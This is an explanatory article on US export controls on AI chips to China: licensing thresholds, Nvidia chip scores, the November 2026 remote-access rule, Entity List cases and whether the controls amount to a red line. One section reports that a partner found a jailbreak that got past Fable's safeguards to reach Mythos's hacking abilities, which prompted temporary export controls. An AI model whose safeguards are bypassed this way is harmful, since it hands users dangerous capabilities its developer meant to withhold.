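# How Beijing Reads US Chip Export Controls: Do They Declare a Limit on Chinese AI?

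## What are the chip controls, and how could they declare a red line?

Since October 2022, US chip export controls have required companies to get a government licence before supplying China with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, the tools to make them or, in some cases, remote use of the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces the controls. On 16 November 2026, BIS released a new rule restricting how much computing power Chinese firms can rent from data centres abroad. The next day, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* in The Straits Times. President Xi Jinping was due to host President Donald Trump in Shenzhen within days.

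A red line is a limit that one state tells another not to cross, with a consequence for crossing it. The question is whether American officials, by withholding chips, told Chinese leaders how far Chinese AI may go, and whether Chinese leaders took the rules that way. Neither government has called the chip controls a red line, so this reading is an inference that has to be tested against the text of the rules, the words of officials on both sides, and what China then did.

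In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS said the November rule was meant to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of coercion over the rule, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). On 1 December MOFCOM called the rule an attempt to suppress China's AI development, according to Global Times' *China firmly opposes US 'business risk advisory'*.

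The nearest thing to red-line language came from Congress. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (CCP), said that the rule "sends a message to the CCP" in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moolenaar does not speak for the administration. His message was that the United States would not sell China its best chips, and he did not say how capable Chinese AI may become by other means. According to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, Rush Doshi, who directed China affairs on the National Security Council under President Biden, attributed the rule to a domestic cause, the controversy around Jensen Huang, who had just resigned as chief executive of the chip designer Nvidia.

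### How the controls work

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular buyer. BIS keeps the Commerce Control List, a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. It gives reasons for controlling each item, and those reasons determine which destinations require a licence. In October 2022 BIS added advanced chips, computers containing them and certain chipmaking equipment to the list, as Kannan and Rizvi (2022) explain in *What's in the Commerce Department's Recent Export Controls on Technology*. It also created a new reason for control that applied specifically to China.

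Most applications under that heading met a presumption of denial, meaning that the reviewing official started from refusal and the applicant had to show why the sale should go ahead. The Washington think tank CSIS, in *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, described the result as a licence requirement in law and a ban in practice. The review policy matters as much as the list, because BIS can change the policy without changing the list. It did so in January 2026 with its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China and Macau.

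The Entity List names organisations that BIS considers a threat to US security or foreign policy, and a supplier needs a licence to send them specified US technology. In October 2022 BIS tightened the terms for 28 Chinese organisations on the list, including the National University of Defense Technology and several national supercomputing centres. Kannan and Rizvi report that it set a presumption of denial for 23 of the 28.

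Restricting sales to named buyers had worked poorly against the Chinese military, which is one reason the 2022 rules went further. In 2015 the Obama administration stopped Intel from selling its high-end Xeon processors to Chinese military supercomputing centres. According to CSIS, shell companies kept buying the processors, and the National University of Defense Technology used them to build new world-class supercomputers. BIS also argued that China's policy of "military-civil fusion", which joins commercial technology to military use, made it hard to tell who would end up using what. The 2022 rules on AI chips therefore covered every buyer operating in China, including an American company with a data centre there.

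The United States also claims authority over goods that never enter the country. Under the foreign direct product rule, an item made abroad with no American parts falls under US controls if it meets two conditions. It must be made using US technology or software, or in a plant whose major equipment derives from such technology, and it must be going to a destination or use that the rule covers. CSIS noted in 2022 that every advanced chip factory in the world depends on US technology, so an AI chip that a Chinese firm designs and has made in another country is subject to US rules. A factory that makes it without a licence risks losing its supply of American machines. Chinese officials call this kind of reach "long-arm jurisdiction".

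The controls left a gap for rented computing power. BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its regulations, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Then, in October 2023, it barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China, but it did not expressly say whether selling computing time to a Chinese customer counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there served the demand that Chinese firms could no longer meet at home.

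The November 2026 rule reverses that advice for large users. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives Chinese companies more than a set amount of computing power. VOA put that amount at roughly 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. A foreign data centre that already has the chips must also ask BIS for authorisation if it starts to serve Chinese customers above that amount, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026).

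### Why the controls aim at compute

Compute is the processing capacity that developers use to train and run AI systems. BIS explained why it restricts compute in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (Federal Register, 2025). It argued that large AI models can help in designing weapons of mass destruction and can make military planning faster and more accurate, and that building them takes so much processing power that it requires advanced chips. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) compared chips to uranium in the nuclear age, because a state that controls the material can limit what others build from it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt formerly ran Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

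The comparison depends on few countries being able to make the material. CSIS counted four points in the supply chain where the United States was dominant in 2022:

- the design of AI chips, where one estimate gave Nvidia 95 percent of sales in China;
- the software that engineers use to lay out billions of transistors on a chip;
- the machines that manufacture chips;
- the components inside those machines.

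Companies in allied and partner countries hold other parts of the supply chain. Germany's Siemens owns one of the three leading suppliers of design software, and Taiwan is central to AI chip production. China was well behind in manufacturing. SMIC, its most advanced maker of logic chips, began mass-producing 14-nanometre chips in 2022, eight years after Intel. CSIS thought the machine components would be the hardest of the four for China to replace, because Chinese firms would have to repeat about seventy years of American industrial work.

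### The parts of a red line

A red line consists of a forbidden act, a consequence and an assurance. For example, a government might warn its neighbour that it will bomb the bridges if the neighbour's troops cross the river, and promise to spare the bridges if the troops stay where they are. Without that promise, the neighbour may expect the bombing either way, and then the threat gives it no reason to hold its troops back.

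Each of these is hard to find in the chip controls. The rules forbid acts by exporters, factories and data-centre operators. As the lawyers quoted above summarise them, they set no limit on the ability of Chinese AI models, so any act forbidden to Beijing has to be inferred. The forbidden act should also be knowable in advance, which the November rule calls into question. According to *BIS Buys a New Toaster*, BIS now holds that renting compute to Chinese firms had been a breach since 2023. If so, Chinese customers spent three years over a limit that many of them could not have known about.

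The penalties BIS attached to the November rule are for evasion. BIS may restrict imports from countries that tolerate evasion, or downgrade their export status, and it may put foreign persons who take part on the Entity List, according to Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026). None of these penalties depends on how good Chinese AI becomes. The best candidate for an assurance is case-by-case review, which BIS also adopted for licences under the new data-centre control, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Such review gives an individual sale some chance of approval, but it is not a promise to ease the controls if China keeps its AI below some level.

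A simpler account of the controls is that they are meant as denial, which means making something physically harder for a rival to do, whatever the rival believes or chooses. Deterrence means persuading a rival not to do it by threatening a consequence. CSIS read the October 2022 rules as denial on a very large scale, intended to push China's chip technology below the level it had already reached and to put SMIC's 14-nanometre production line out of business. Such a policy can succeed even if nobody in Beijing considers what message it sends. Strategists also speak of "deterrence by denial", where a rival gives up because success looks hopeless, but this too depends on how the rival judges its chances.

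One measure can both deny and deter, sometimes for different audiences. The November rule denies compute to Chinese firms, and its threat of penalties is a deterrent to other governments that might tolerate evasion. The foreign direct product rule denies chips to China by deterring foreign factories. They fear losing American machines, so they refuse to supply their Chinese customers. The same rules may only deny China chips, without deterring it. To deter Beijing, they would have to convince its leaders that something worse could follow and that restraint would avert it. Some theorists think a measure that costs its sender money, as these controls do through lost chip sales, is more convincing than a speech.

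### Why strategists discuss red lines for AI

*Superintelligence Strategy* makes the best-known proposal for deterrence between AI powers. It starts from a race to build superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that rushes ahead endangers its rivals if it loses control of its system, and also if it keeps control, because it may then gain weapons or intelligence good enough to overturn the nuclear balance. The rivals therefore have a motive to stop the project before it is complete, by means ranging from covert cyberattacks that spoil a training run to physical strikes on data centres. Since each state knows that the others might do this, none dares to make an open bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and argue that it already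 describes the position of the leading AI powers.

Hendrycks and colleagues offer precedents for the motive for sabotage. The United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, once proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. The claim that the arrangement already exists is harder to accept. It depends on sabotage being fairly easy, and on rivals spotting a dangerous project in time and roughly agreeing on what counts as one. To help rivals agree, the proposal calls for "clearly communicated escalation ladders", sequences of steps from mild to severe that each side knows beforehand. It also recommends building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see some of what happens inside them. Hendrycks and colleagues call defining thresholds and signalling intent a "wicked" problem, one with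 ambiguous requirements and no final solution.

A chip control could in principle be the lowest rung of such a ladder, a mild penalty meant to warn of harsher ones. But the executive summary of *Superintelligence Strategy* places chip restrictions under nonproliferation, which aims to keep advanced chips from terrorists and other rogue actors. It relies on the threat of sabotage to restrain superpowers. Treating the US controls on China as a red line therefore combines two policies that the proposal keeps separate. It also leaves Beijing to guess what the harsher penalties would be.

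### Timeline, October 2022 to November 2026

- **7 October 2022:** BIS restricts exports to China of advanced chips, supercomputer components and chipmaking tools.
- **17 October 2023:** BIS tightens the 2022 rules, as it announces in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023).
- **2 December 2024:** BIS adds 140 organisations to the Entity List and restricts high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, according to Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*.
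- **January 2025:** The Biden administration issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which extends chip controls to most of the world.
- **May 2025:** BIS says it will not enforce that rule. It also issues guidance against Huawei's Ascend AI chips, to which MOFCOM objects in Xinhua's *China calls U.S. attempt to ban Chinese chips "unilateral bullying and protectionism"* (2025).
- **October 2025:** Trump and Xi meet in Busan, and the two governments agree a trade truce, under which each suspends some tariffs and export restrictions.
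- **15 January 2026:** BIS publishes its move to case-by-case review for certain chips bound for China.
- **16 November 2026:** BIS releases the remote-access rule, which takes effect on 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
- **17 November 2026:** MOFCOM threatens countermeasures, in Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).
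- **24 November 2026:** China extends the suspension of its own export controls on gallium, germanium and antimony to 27 January 2027, according to Global Times' *China to continue suspending export controls of dual-use items* (2026).

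## What limit do the chip rules actually set?

The chip controls are mostly numerical thresholds. BIS has set them for chip speed, the speed of a chip's links to other chips, supercomputer size, the fineness of a manufacturing process, memory speed and, since November 2026, the computing power that data centres may provide to Chinese companies without a licence. None of these thresholds concerns what a Chinese AI model can do. BIS has also changed its tests repeatedly, twice after Nvidia designed chips that fell just below the thresholds.

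### October 2022: chips, supercomputers and factories

The first test for an AI chip had two parts, and a chip bound for China needed a licence under it only if it met both. One part measured processing power by multiplying the chip's operations per second, in trillions, by their bit length, which is the number of binary digits the chip uses for each number. BIS set the threshold at 4,800. Shorter numbers are less precise but quicker to process, and AI developers often use them. Multiplying by bit length puts operations of different precision on one scale.

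The other part set a communication threshold of 600 gigabytes per second, totaled across all of a chip's connections except those to working memory, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022). Developers train large models on thousands of chips at once, and the chips have to exchange results constantly, so slow links can leave fast processors idle.

BIS set a separate threshold for supercomputers, which the accounting firm KPMG quotes. It covers a system with a theoretical capacity of at least 100 petaflops at 64 bits, or 200 at 32 bits, inside 41,600 cubic feet, roughly half the volume of an Olympic swimming pool. A petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second. About 5,100 of Nvidia's A100 chips would reach the 64-bit figure. Because of the volume limit, the threshold does not cover computing power spread through a larger building.

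In the same rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the agency restricted supplies to Chinese factories that made advanced chips. It drew three lines:

- for logic chips, which do the calculating, a process of 16 or 14 nanometres or finer, or a design with transistors that rise above the surface of the silicon;
- for DRAM, a computer's working memory, a spacing of 18 nanometres or less;
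- for NAND flash, which stores data when the power is off, 128 layers or more.

The line for logic chips took in SMIC's 14-nanometre process.

### Scoring Nvidia's chips

In 2023 BIS gave the processing measure the name total processing performance, or TPP. The calculation is short:

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length

According to Nvidia's published speeds, the A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits. Its score is therefore 312 × 16 = 4,992, which was 4 percent above the 4,800 threshold. At half the bit length, 8 bits, it runs twice as fast, so the score is the same. If a chip's score varies with bit length, the rules use the highest score.

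BIS calculates TPP from a chip's "dense" processing speed. Nvidia often advertises a "sparse" speed, which is twice as high because the chip skips some multiplications by zero. The H100, Nvidia's next major AI chip, has a dense speed of 989.5 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives a TPP of 15,832. The H200 has the same TPP because it differs only in having larger and faster memory. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, performs 148 trillion operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368.

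The table gives these scores for the versions Nvidia sells for large servers. Performance density, a measure BIS added in 2023, is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres.

| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Memory speed (GB/s) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 2,039 | 6.0 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 2,039 | 6.0 |
| H100 | 15,832 | 900 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
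| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | 3,350 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | 2.9 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | 19.4 |

Nvidia responded to the 2022 test with the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 with links slowed to 400 gigabytes per second. A chip needed a licence only if it met both parts of the test, so the slower links exempted them, even though the H800 still had more than three times BIS's threshold for processing performance. Chinese buyers lost some efficiency in large training runs but almost no calculating speed.

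### October 2023: closing one gap and leaving another

A year later, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) dropped link speed from the test. A data-centre chip now needed a licence if its TPP was at least 4,800, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its performance density was at least 5.92. The density test was meant to stop buyers from getting around the 4,800 threshold by combining many small chips that each fall below it. Under the new rules, the A800 and H800 both needed a licence.

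Below this, BIS created an intermediate band for data-centre chips with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. An exporter could sell such a chip to China after notifying BIS and giving it time to object.

The H20 fell outside both bands. Its TPP was 32 points, or 1.3 percent, below 2,400, and its density of 2.9 was about 9 percent below 3.2. If the chip had performed 150 trillion operations per second instead of 148, Nvidia would have had to notify BIS before selling it. Its TPP was less than half the 4,800 threshold.

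Nvidia kept the H20 within the 2023 limit by giving up about 85 percent of the H100's processing performance. It kept the H100's fast links and fitted faster memory, neither of which the 2023 test counted. This made the chip well suited to inference, which means running a finished model, because the processor often spends more time waiting for data than calculating. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence because of its memory and link speeds, but within months the administration allowed sales again.

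The 2023 rule also extended the chip licence requirement to dozens of other countries, mostly to stop chips from reaching China indirectly. BIS reviewed applications for these countries with a presumption of approval, unless the country was under a US arms embargo or the buyer was headquartered in such a country or in Macau. China is on the embargo list, which BIS calls Country Group D:5.

### Memory and model weights

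In December 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its controls to high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). This memory consists of chips stacked beside the processor so that data has less far to travel. The rule covered memory with a speed of more than 2 gigabytes per second for each square millimetre of the stack, which every type then in production exceeded. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, described the aims as delaying China's advanced AI and impairing its domestic chip industry. The new control did not cover memory already mounted in one package with a processor, so the H20 stayed legal, but a Chinese company designing a rival chip lost access to the same memory.

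The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 contained the first control on AI models themselves. It covered weights, the billions of numbers that a model learns in training and that are needed to run it. A company needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model, one whose developer keeps its weights private, if training had taken 10<sup>26</sup> operations or more. BIS exempted models whose weights were public. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the best public ones, because keeping them from China would achieve little.

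Of all BIS's thresholds, this one came closest to measuring AI capability. But it counted the operations used to train a model, and two developers can get very different results from the same number of operations. The control also dealt with models that China might obtain from others. It would not have applied to a Chinese company that trained an equally powerful model on its own computers in Beijing, because the company would not have been exporting anything.

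According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), BIS gave up enforcing the framework in May 2025, before most of its requirements were due to apply, and the November 2026 rule formally removed the control on model weights.

### January 2026: a higher line, with conditions

The case-by-case review that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced in January 2026 applies only to chips exported directly from the United States with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The H200, with a TPP of 15,832, is well below the TPP limit. AMD's MI325X, the other chip BIS named as an example, performs about 1,307 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, which gives it a TPP of about 20,900. BIS therefore set the TPP limit just above the level of a chip already on sale.

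Until then, the same people in Washington had treated a chip with a quarter of that TPP as too powerful to sell to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the increase implemented President Trump's December 2025 announcement that he would allow such sales in exchange for a 25 percent fee.

The conditions are as informative as the number. To qualify, an exporter must show that:

- American customers will not wait longer for their chips because of the sale, and factories will not divert capacity from them;
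- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will not exceed 50 percent of shipments to customers in the United States;
- the buyer will screen its own customers and prevent unauthorised remote use;
- an independent laboratory in the United States has checked the chips' performance.

The chip must also have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. A chip that Nvidia designs afterwards to fit under the limit, as it did with the A800, H800 and H20, therefore does not qualify.

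BIS came close to stating a limit for China when it explained the conditions. It said they should ensure that the destination's computing capabilities "do not exceed the capabilities or supply capacity of the United States". On this reasoning the limit is relative, and China may have a great deal of compute as long as the United States has more. A manufacturer that sold a million H200s to American customers could seek licences for up to 500,000 for China, and if its American sales doubled, so would that ceiling. But BIS was explaining the conditions of only one licensing policy, and it attached no consequence for China if China drew ahead by building its own chips.

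### June 2026: a licence for two American models

For eighteen days in the summer of 2026, the United States again applied export controls to AI models. On 12 June the Commerce Department issued an order covering Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the most advanced models from the American developer Anthropic, according to Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Mythos is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. Fable is a version of Mythos with extra safeguards for public use.

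The order required Anthropic to suspend all use by foreign nationals, including its own employees (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, CNN). In response, Anthropic disabled both models for its customers. The government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, found what it called a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. Anthropic replied that the jailbreaks were simple and that other public models had similar weaknesses.

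On 26 June the government let Anthropic release Mythos to some trusted American organisations, and on 30 June it withdrew the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that exporting them no longer required a licence. In the letter, which Reuters saw, he said the company had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, work with the government on standards for future releases, and report malicious activity.

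Unlike the chip rules, the Mythos order was a control on a capability, because the government was reacting to what a model could do. It was a poor message to China because it shut out every foreigner, including British and Japanese users, and concerned an American company's product. Reuters reported it in the context of a general worry that military intelligence users in China, Russia or elsewhere might misuse advanced models. A reader in Beijing could conclude that Washington considered Mythos too dangerous to share, at least for a time, but would have to make a further inference to conclude that Washington would punish China for building something like it.

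### November 2026: rented computing power

The latest threshold is 12 million TPP, added up over all the chips that a data centre, or a group of data centres sharing work over a network as if they were one, makes available to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing the technology site TechCrunch, equates this to about 750 H100s or H200s. It also equals 333 of Nvidia's B200s, a later chip with a TPP of 36,000, which explains why other accounts put the figure at roughly 330 advanced chips.

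Several features make this line harder to evade than the earlier ones. BIS normally does not regulate a foreign product that contains only a small share of American parts, but that exemption does not apply here. Access through a middleman counts. So does computing power that someone else uses to train or supply a model for a Chinese company, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). If a data centre cannot or will not say who its customers are, the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping.

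The rule also restricts other ways for Chinese companies to get advanced chips. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because BIS sees a higher risk of diversion, and Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt in the first five countries if the supplier files monthly reports. BIS also made it harder for contract factories to accept advanced designs from Chinese companies. A factory must presume that such a design is for a restricted data-centre chip, and the rule removes two of the ways it could show otherwise, as National Law Review explains.

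The rules exempt commercial recommender systems, the software that picks videos or products for users of social media and online shops. A data centre that relies on this exemption must file with BIS and use the computing power for nothing else. This suggests that BIS was trying to separate ordinary commercial AI from more general AI, though it did so by what the computing is used for and set no measure of the AI's ability.

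Data centres that already served Chinese companies above the line have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from 19 November, to obtain a licence. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions", according to the rule as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Until then, they also face uncertainty about whether their past rentals were legal. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that the agency's 2023 restriction on chips for Chinese companies abroad was still in force, but told legitimate data-centre operators that they need not stop using chips they already had, until further notice. The agency later claimed that renting those chips to Chinese companies had been a breach since 2023, which Morrison Foerster call "contestable".

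The legal basis is also uncertain. BIS had urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the agency's authority to remote access. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought existing law might not cover it. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the 12 million figure.

### A cap on inputs

Compute is only a loose measure of AI capability, as the November line shows. At full theoretical speed, 12 million TPP of chips would need more than four years to perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations, the threshold BIS used in 2025 to identify the most advanced closed models. By that comparison the line is strict. But the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that the final training of its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time, and V3 ranked with leading American models when it appeared in December 2024. A customer with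 750 similar chips could do that training in about five months without anyone needing a licence.

The gap between the two calculations comes from efficiency. DeepSeek needed far less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and as developers find better methods, the same chips produce more capable models. A cap on compute slows this progress, because companies also use compute to test new methods, but it does not set a level at which progress stops. If a Chinese company trained the best model in the world on chips it was allowed to buy, it would not cross any of the lines described here.

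A fixed threshold also becomes stricter as the best chips improve. When BIS chose 4,800 in October 2022, that was 96 percent of the TPP of the A100, the chip most AI developers then used. It was 30 percent of the H100's TPP and is 13 percent of the B200's. The same threshold that kept Chinese companies close behind their American competitors in processing performance per chip in 2022 kept them far behind two years later. The 12 million TPP threshold will tighten in the same way, since it takes fewer chips to reach it with each generation.

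This makes it hard for anyone in Beijing to infer a limit from the rules. The 4,800 figure might mean that China may have chips as good as those of 2020 but no better, or that China must stay a certain distance behind, in which case the figure should rise as American chips improve. BIS left it unchanged for three years, then in January 2026 set a new figure for licence review more than four times as high. That fits the second reading better, although a president who wanted the revenue would have made the same change.

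### The CoCom precedent

Western governments had the same trouble with computers during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated restrictions on exports to the Soviet bloc and China through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom). CoCom's lists set performance thresholds for computers, and its members repeatedly raised those thresholds because once-rare machines became ordinary office equipment that a determined buyer could find almost anywhere.

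The United States kept doing this after CoCom closed. In 1996, it required a licence to export computers that could perform more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China and Russia. By 2002 the threshold was 190,000 million, some 27 times higher. Officials raised it to keep the restriction enforceable while maintaining a lead, not because they had decided that China deserved more powerful computers.

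The CoCom precedent makes it likely that BIS's thresholds are also practical tools for preserving a lead. CoCom's thresholds for computers mostly rose, so a buyer could expect to get a forbidden machine by waiting a few years. From 2022 to 2024 the chip controls tightened instead, a difference Chinese officials could hardly miss. BIS barred the A800 and H800, which it had previously allowed, and then added controls on memory, so a Chinese company that waited could buy less.

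### Stopping just short of the line

In *Advancing without Attacking* (2018), the political scientist Dan Altman argued that states make gains in a crisis without starting a war by looking for weaknesses in a rival's red lines and taking what they can without crossing them. A red line can be weak because it is imprecise, so nobody can be sure where it runs, or because it is incomplete and leaves a way around. His main case is the Berlin blockade of 1948–49, in which the Soviet Union cut the land routes to West Berlin without attacking the Western garrisons, and the Western powers flew supplies over the blockade without attacking the Soviet forces.

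The chip controls match this pattern in part. The 2022 test was exact to the gigabyte but incomplete, because a chip could keep its full processing speed and still pass if its links to other chips were slow enough. The 2023 test left out memory. The restriction on exports "for an entity" based in China did not make clear whether it covered rented computing power, and data-centre operators in South-East Asia used the gap. Each time, business expanded just within the limit, as one would expect from Altman's argument.

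In Altman's cases, however, a rival government tests the line, whereas here it was mostly Nvidia, an American company, that designed products to fit under it to keep its customers. The A800 is therefore weak evidence that Beijing understood a red line and chose to probe it. A company's lawyers can work out what is legal to sell without anyone in the Chinese leadership forming a view of American intentions.

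Responding was also much easier for Washington than it had been in Berlin. When a rival gains something without crossing a red line, a government usually has to accept the loss or use force. BIS could instead publish a new number. This made the controls better at denying China chips, since BIS could close each gap, but worse at communicating a limit. After 2023, a Chinese reader had good reason to think that 4,800 and 600 had never been the real limit. If officials had been content with chips that complied with those figures, they would have left the A800 and H800 alone. They evidently objected to Chinese access to useful amounts of compute, for which they had published no number.

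The revisions can also be read more mildly, as repairs to a technical regulation. BIS issued the 2022 rule as an interim one and invited comments, making clear from the start that details could change. Some of the 2023 revisions answered complaints from industry. One commenter had written that only a small group of specialists could understand the rule, and BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation for chips. On this reading, nobody should have treated the original figures as a promise.

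Both readings are evidence against treating the numbers as a message to Beijing, and a passage in the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2023 rule is especially strong evidence. Companies had asked for longer notice of new controls. BIS answered that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire chipmaking equipment and stockpile parts for supercomputers. BIS kept the notice short because it expected Chinese companies to use any warning to buy more, whereas a government that wants a rival to respect a limit announces it beforehand so that the rival can stop in time.

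## What do blacklistings and penalties add to the message?

A chip threshold applies to every buyer in China, and BIS can set one without accusing anyone. An Entity List entry names an organisation and gives a reason, so Chinese readers can in principle learn from it which conduct Washington objects to. To list an organisation, officials need reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that it has acted against US security or foreign policy or poses a significant risk of doing so. They usually publish the reason in a sentence or two, without the supporting facts.

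American officials have described listings as messages. According to Export Compliance Daily (2024), when BIS listed a group of mostly Pakistani buyers in October 2024, its head, Alan Estevez, said it was telling "malicious actors" they would "pay a price" for violating US controls. For such a message to influence conduct, organisations that change must also be able to get off the list. They can apply for removal, but the voting rules in the Federal Register (2025) make it difficult. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury departments adds names by majority vote but removes them only by unanimous vote.

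### ZTE, Huawei and SMIC

The US government told the telecoms company ZTE exactly what it had done wrong and what it had to do about it. ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to shipping American technology to Iran, and BIS took it off the Entity List, where it had been for a year. In April 2018 BIS concluded that ZTE had lied about disciplining the employees responsible and imposed a seven-year denial order, a harsher measure than a listing, which cut it off from American technology. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its main operations. In June it agreed to pay $1 billion, place another $400 million in escrow, replace its board and spend ten years under compliance monitors chosen by BIS. BIS lifted the ban in July.

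A Chinese company could learn from this that lying to BIS was ruinous and that compliance would end the punishment. But in May President Trump had said that he was working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business because China was losing too many jobs. His intervention suggested that the two leaders could bargain over a penalty. The ban also strengthened Beijing's resolve to depend less on American chips.

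BIS blacklisted Huawei, China's largest telecoms company, in May 2019, citing a US indictment that accused it of violating sanctions on Iran and obstructing justice. Huawei denied the charges. Days after the listing, Trump called the company "very dangerous" and said a trade deal might include it, but no deal removed it from the list. In 2020 BIS extended the restrictions to foreign-made chips, taking them far beyond anything needed to stop sales to Iran. Huawei turned to stockpiles and Chinese suppliers.

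SMIC's listing in December 2020 came closest to combining a complaint about conduct with a technical limit. BIS cited evidence of SMIC's dealings with China's military industry. It set a presumption of denial for items uniquely required to make chips at 10 nanometres or below, and case-by-case review for other items. SMIC denied any military connection. It told investors that the listing would do little short-term damage but would seriously harm its work at 10 nanometres and below.

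SMIC could have read this as an offer to leave its older production lines largely alone if it stayed above 10 nanometres. But the October 2022 factory rules covered 14-nanometre production, which the 2020 terms had left open to case-by-case review. BIS had never promised to keep those terms, but a company that had relied on them would have been badly unprepared for the new rules.

### Zhipu, the Beijing Academy and Inspur

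In January 2025 BIS blacklisted the AI company Zhipu and nine affiliates. According to Geopolitechs' *Zhipu AI*, Zhipu was the first Chinese developer of large language models, the technology behind chatbots, to be blacklisted. BIS said the companies advanced China's military modernisation "through the development and integration of advanced artificial intelligence research". It did not name a weapon, contract or military customer.

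BIS also listed the chip designer Sophgo on the same day, according to Malay Mail (2025). A chip made for Sophgo in Taiwan had ended up in a Huawei AI processor. Other chip designers could avoid Sophgo's trouble by checking where their chips went. Zhipu's offence, as BIS described it, was hard to separate from its ordinary business, because an AI company can turn down military work but can hardly stop doing advanced AI research.

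Zhang (2025) reports in *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big* that Zhipu said the decision had no factual basis. The company also said it had all the core technology it needed and expected no substantial effect on its business. BIS set out no steps Zhipu could take to be removed. In the same rule, though, the committee removed three Indian nuclear organisations to support energy cooperation with India, so an organisation's chances of removal can depend on its government's relations with Washington.

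Two months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) listed the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit research institute, and a related company. In *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), BIS accused them of seeking American items to support military modernisation and said they had "developed large artificial intelligence (AI) models and advanced computing chips for defense purposes". This was more specific than the charge against Zhipu, because BIS tied the models to a use. The penalty also covered more foreign-made goods. The academy called the decision groundless and asked Washington to withdraw it.

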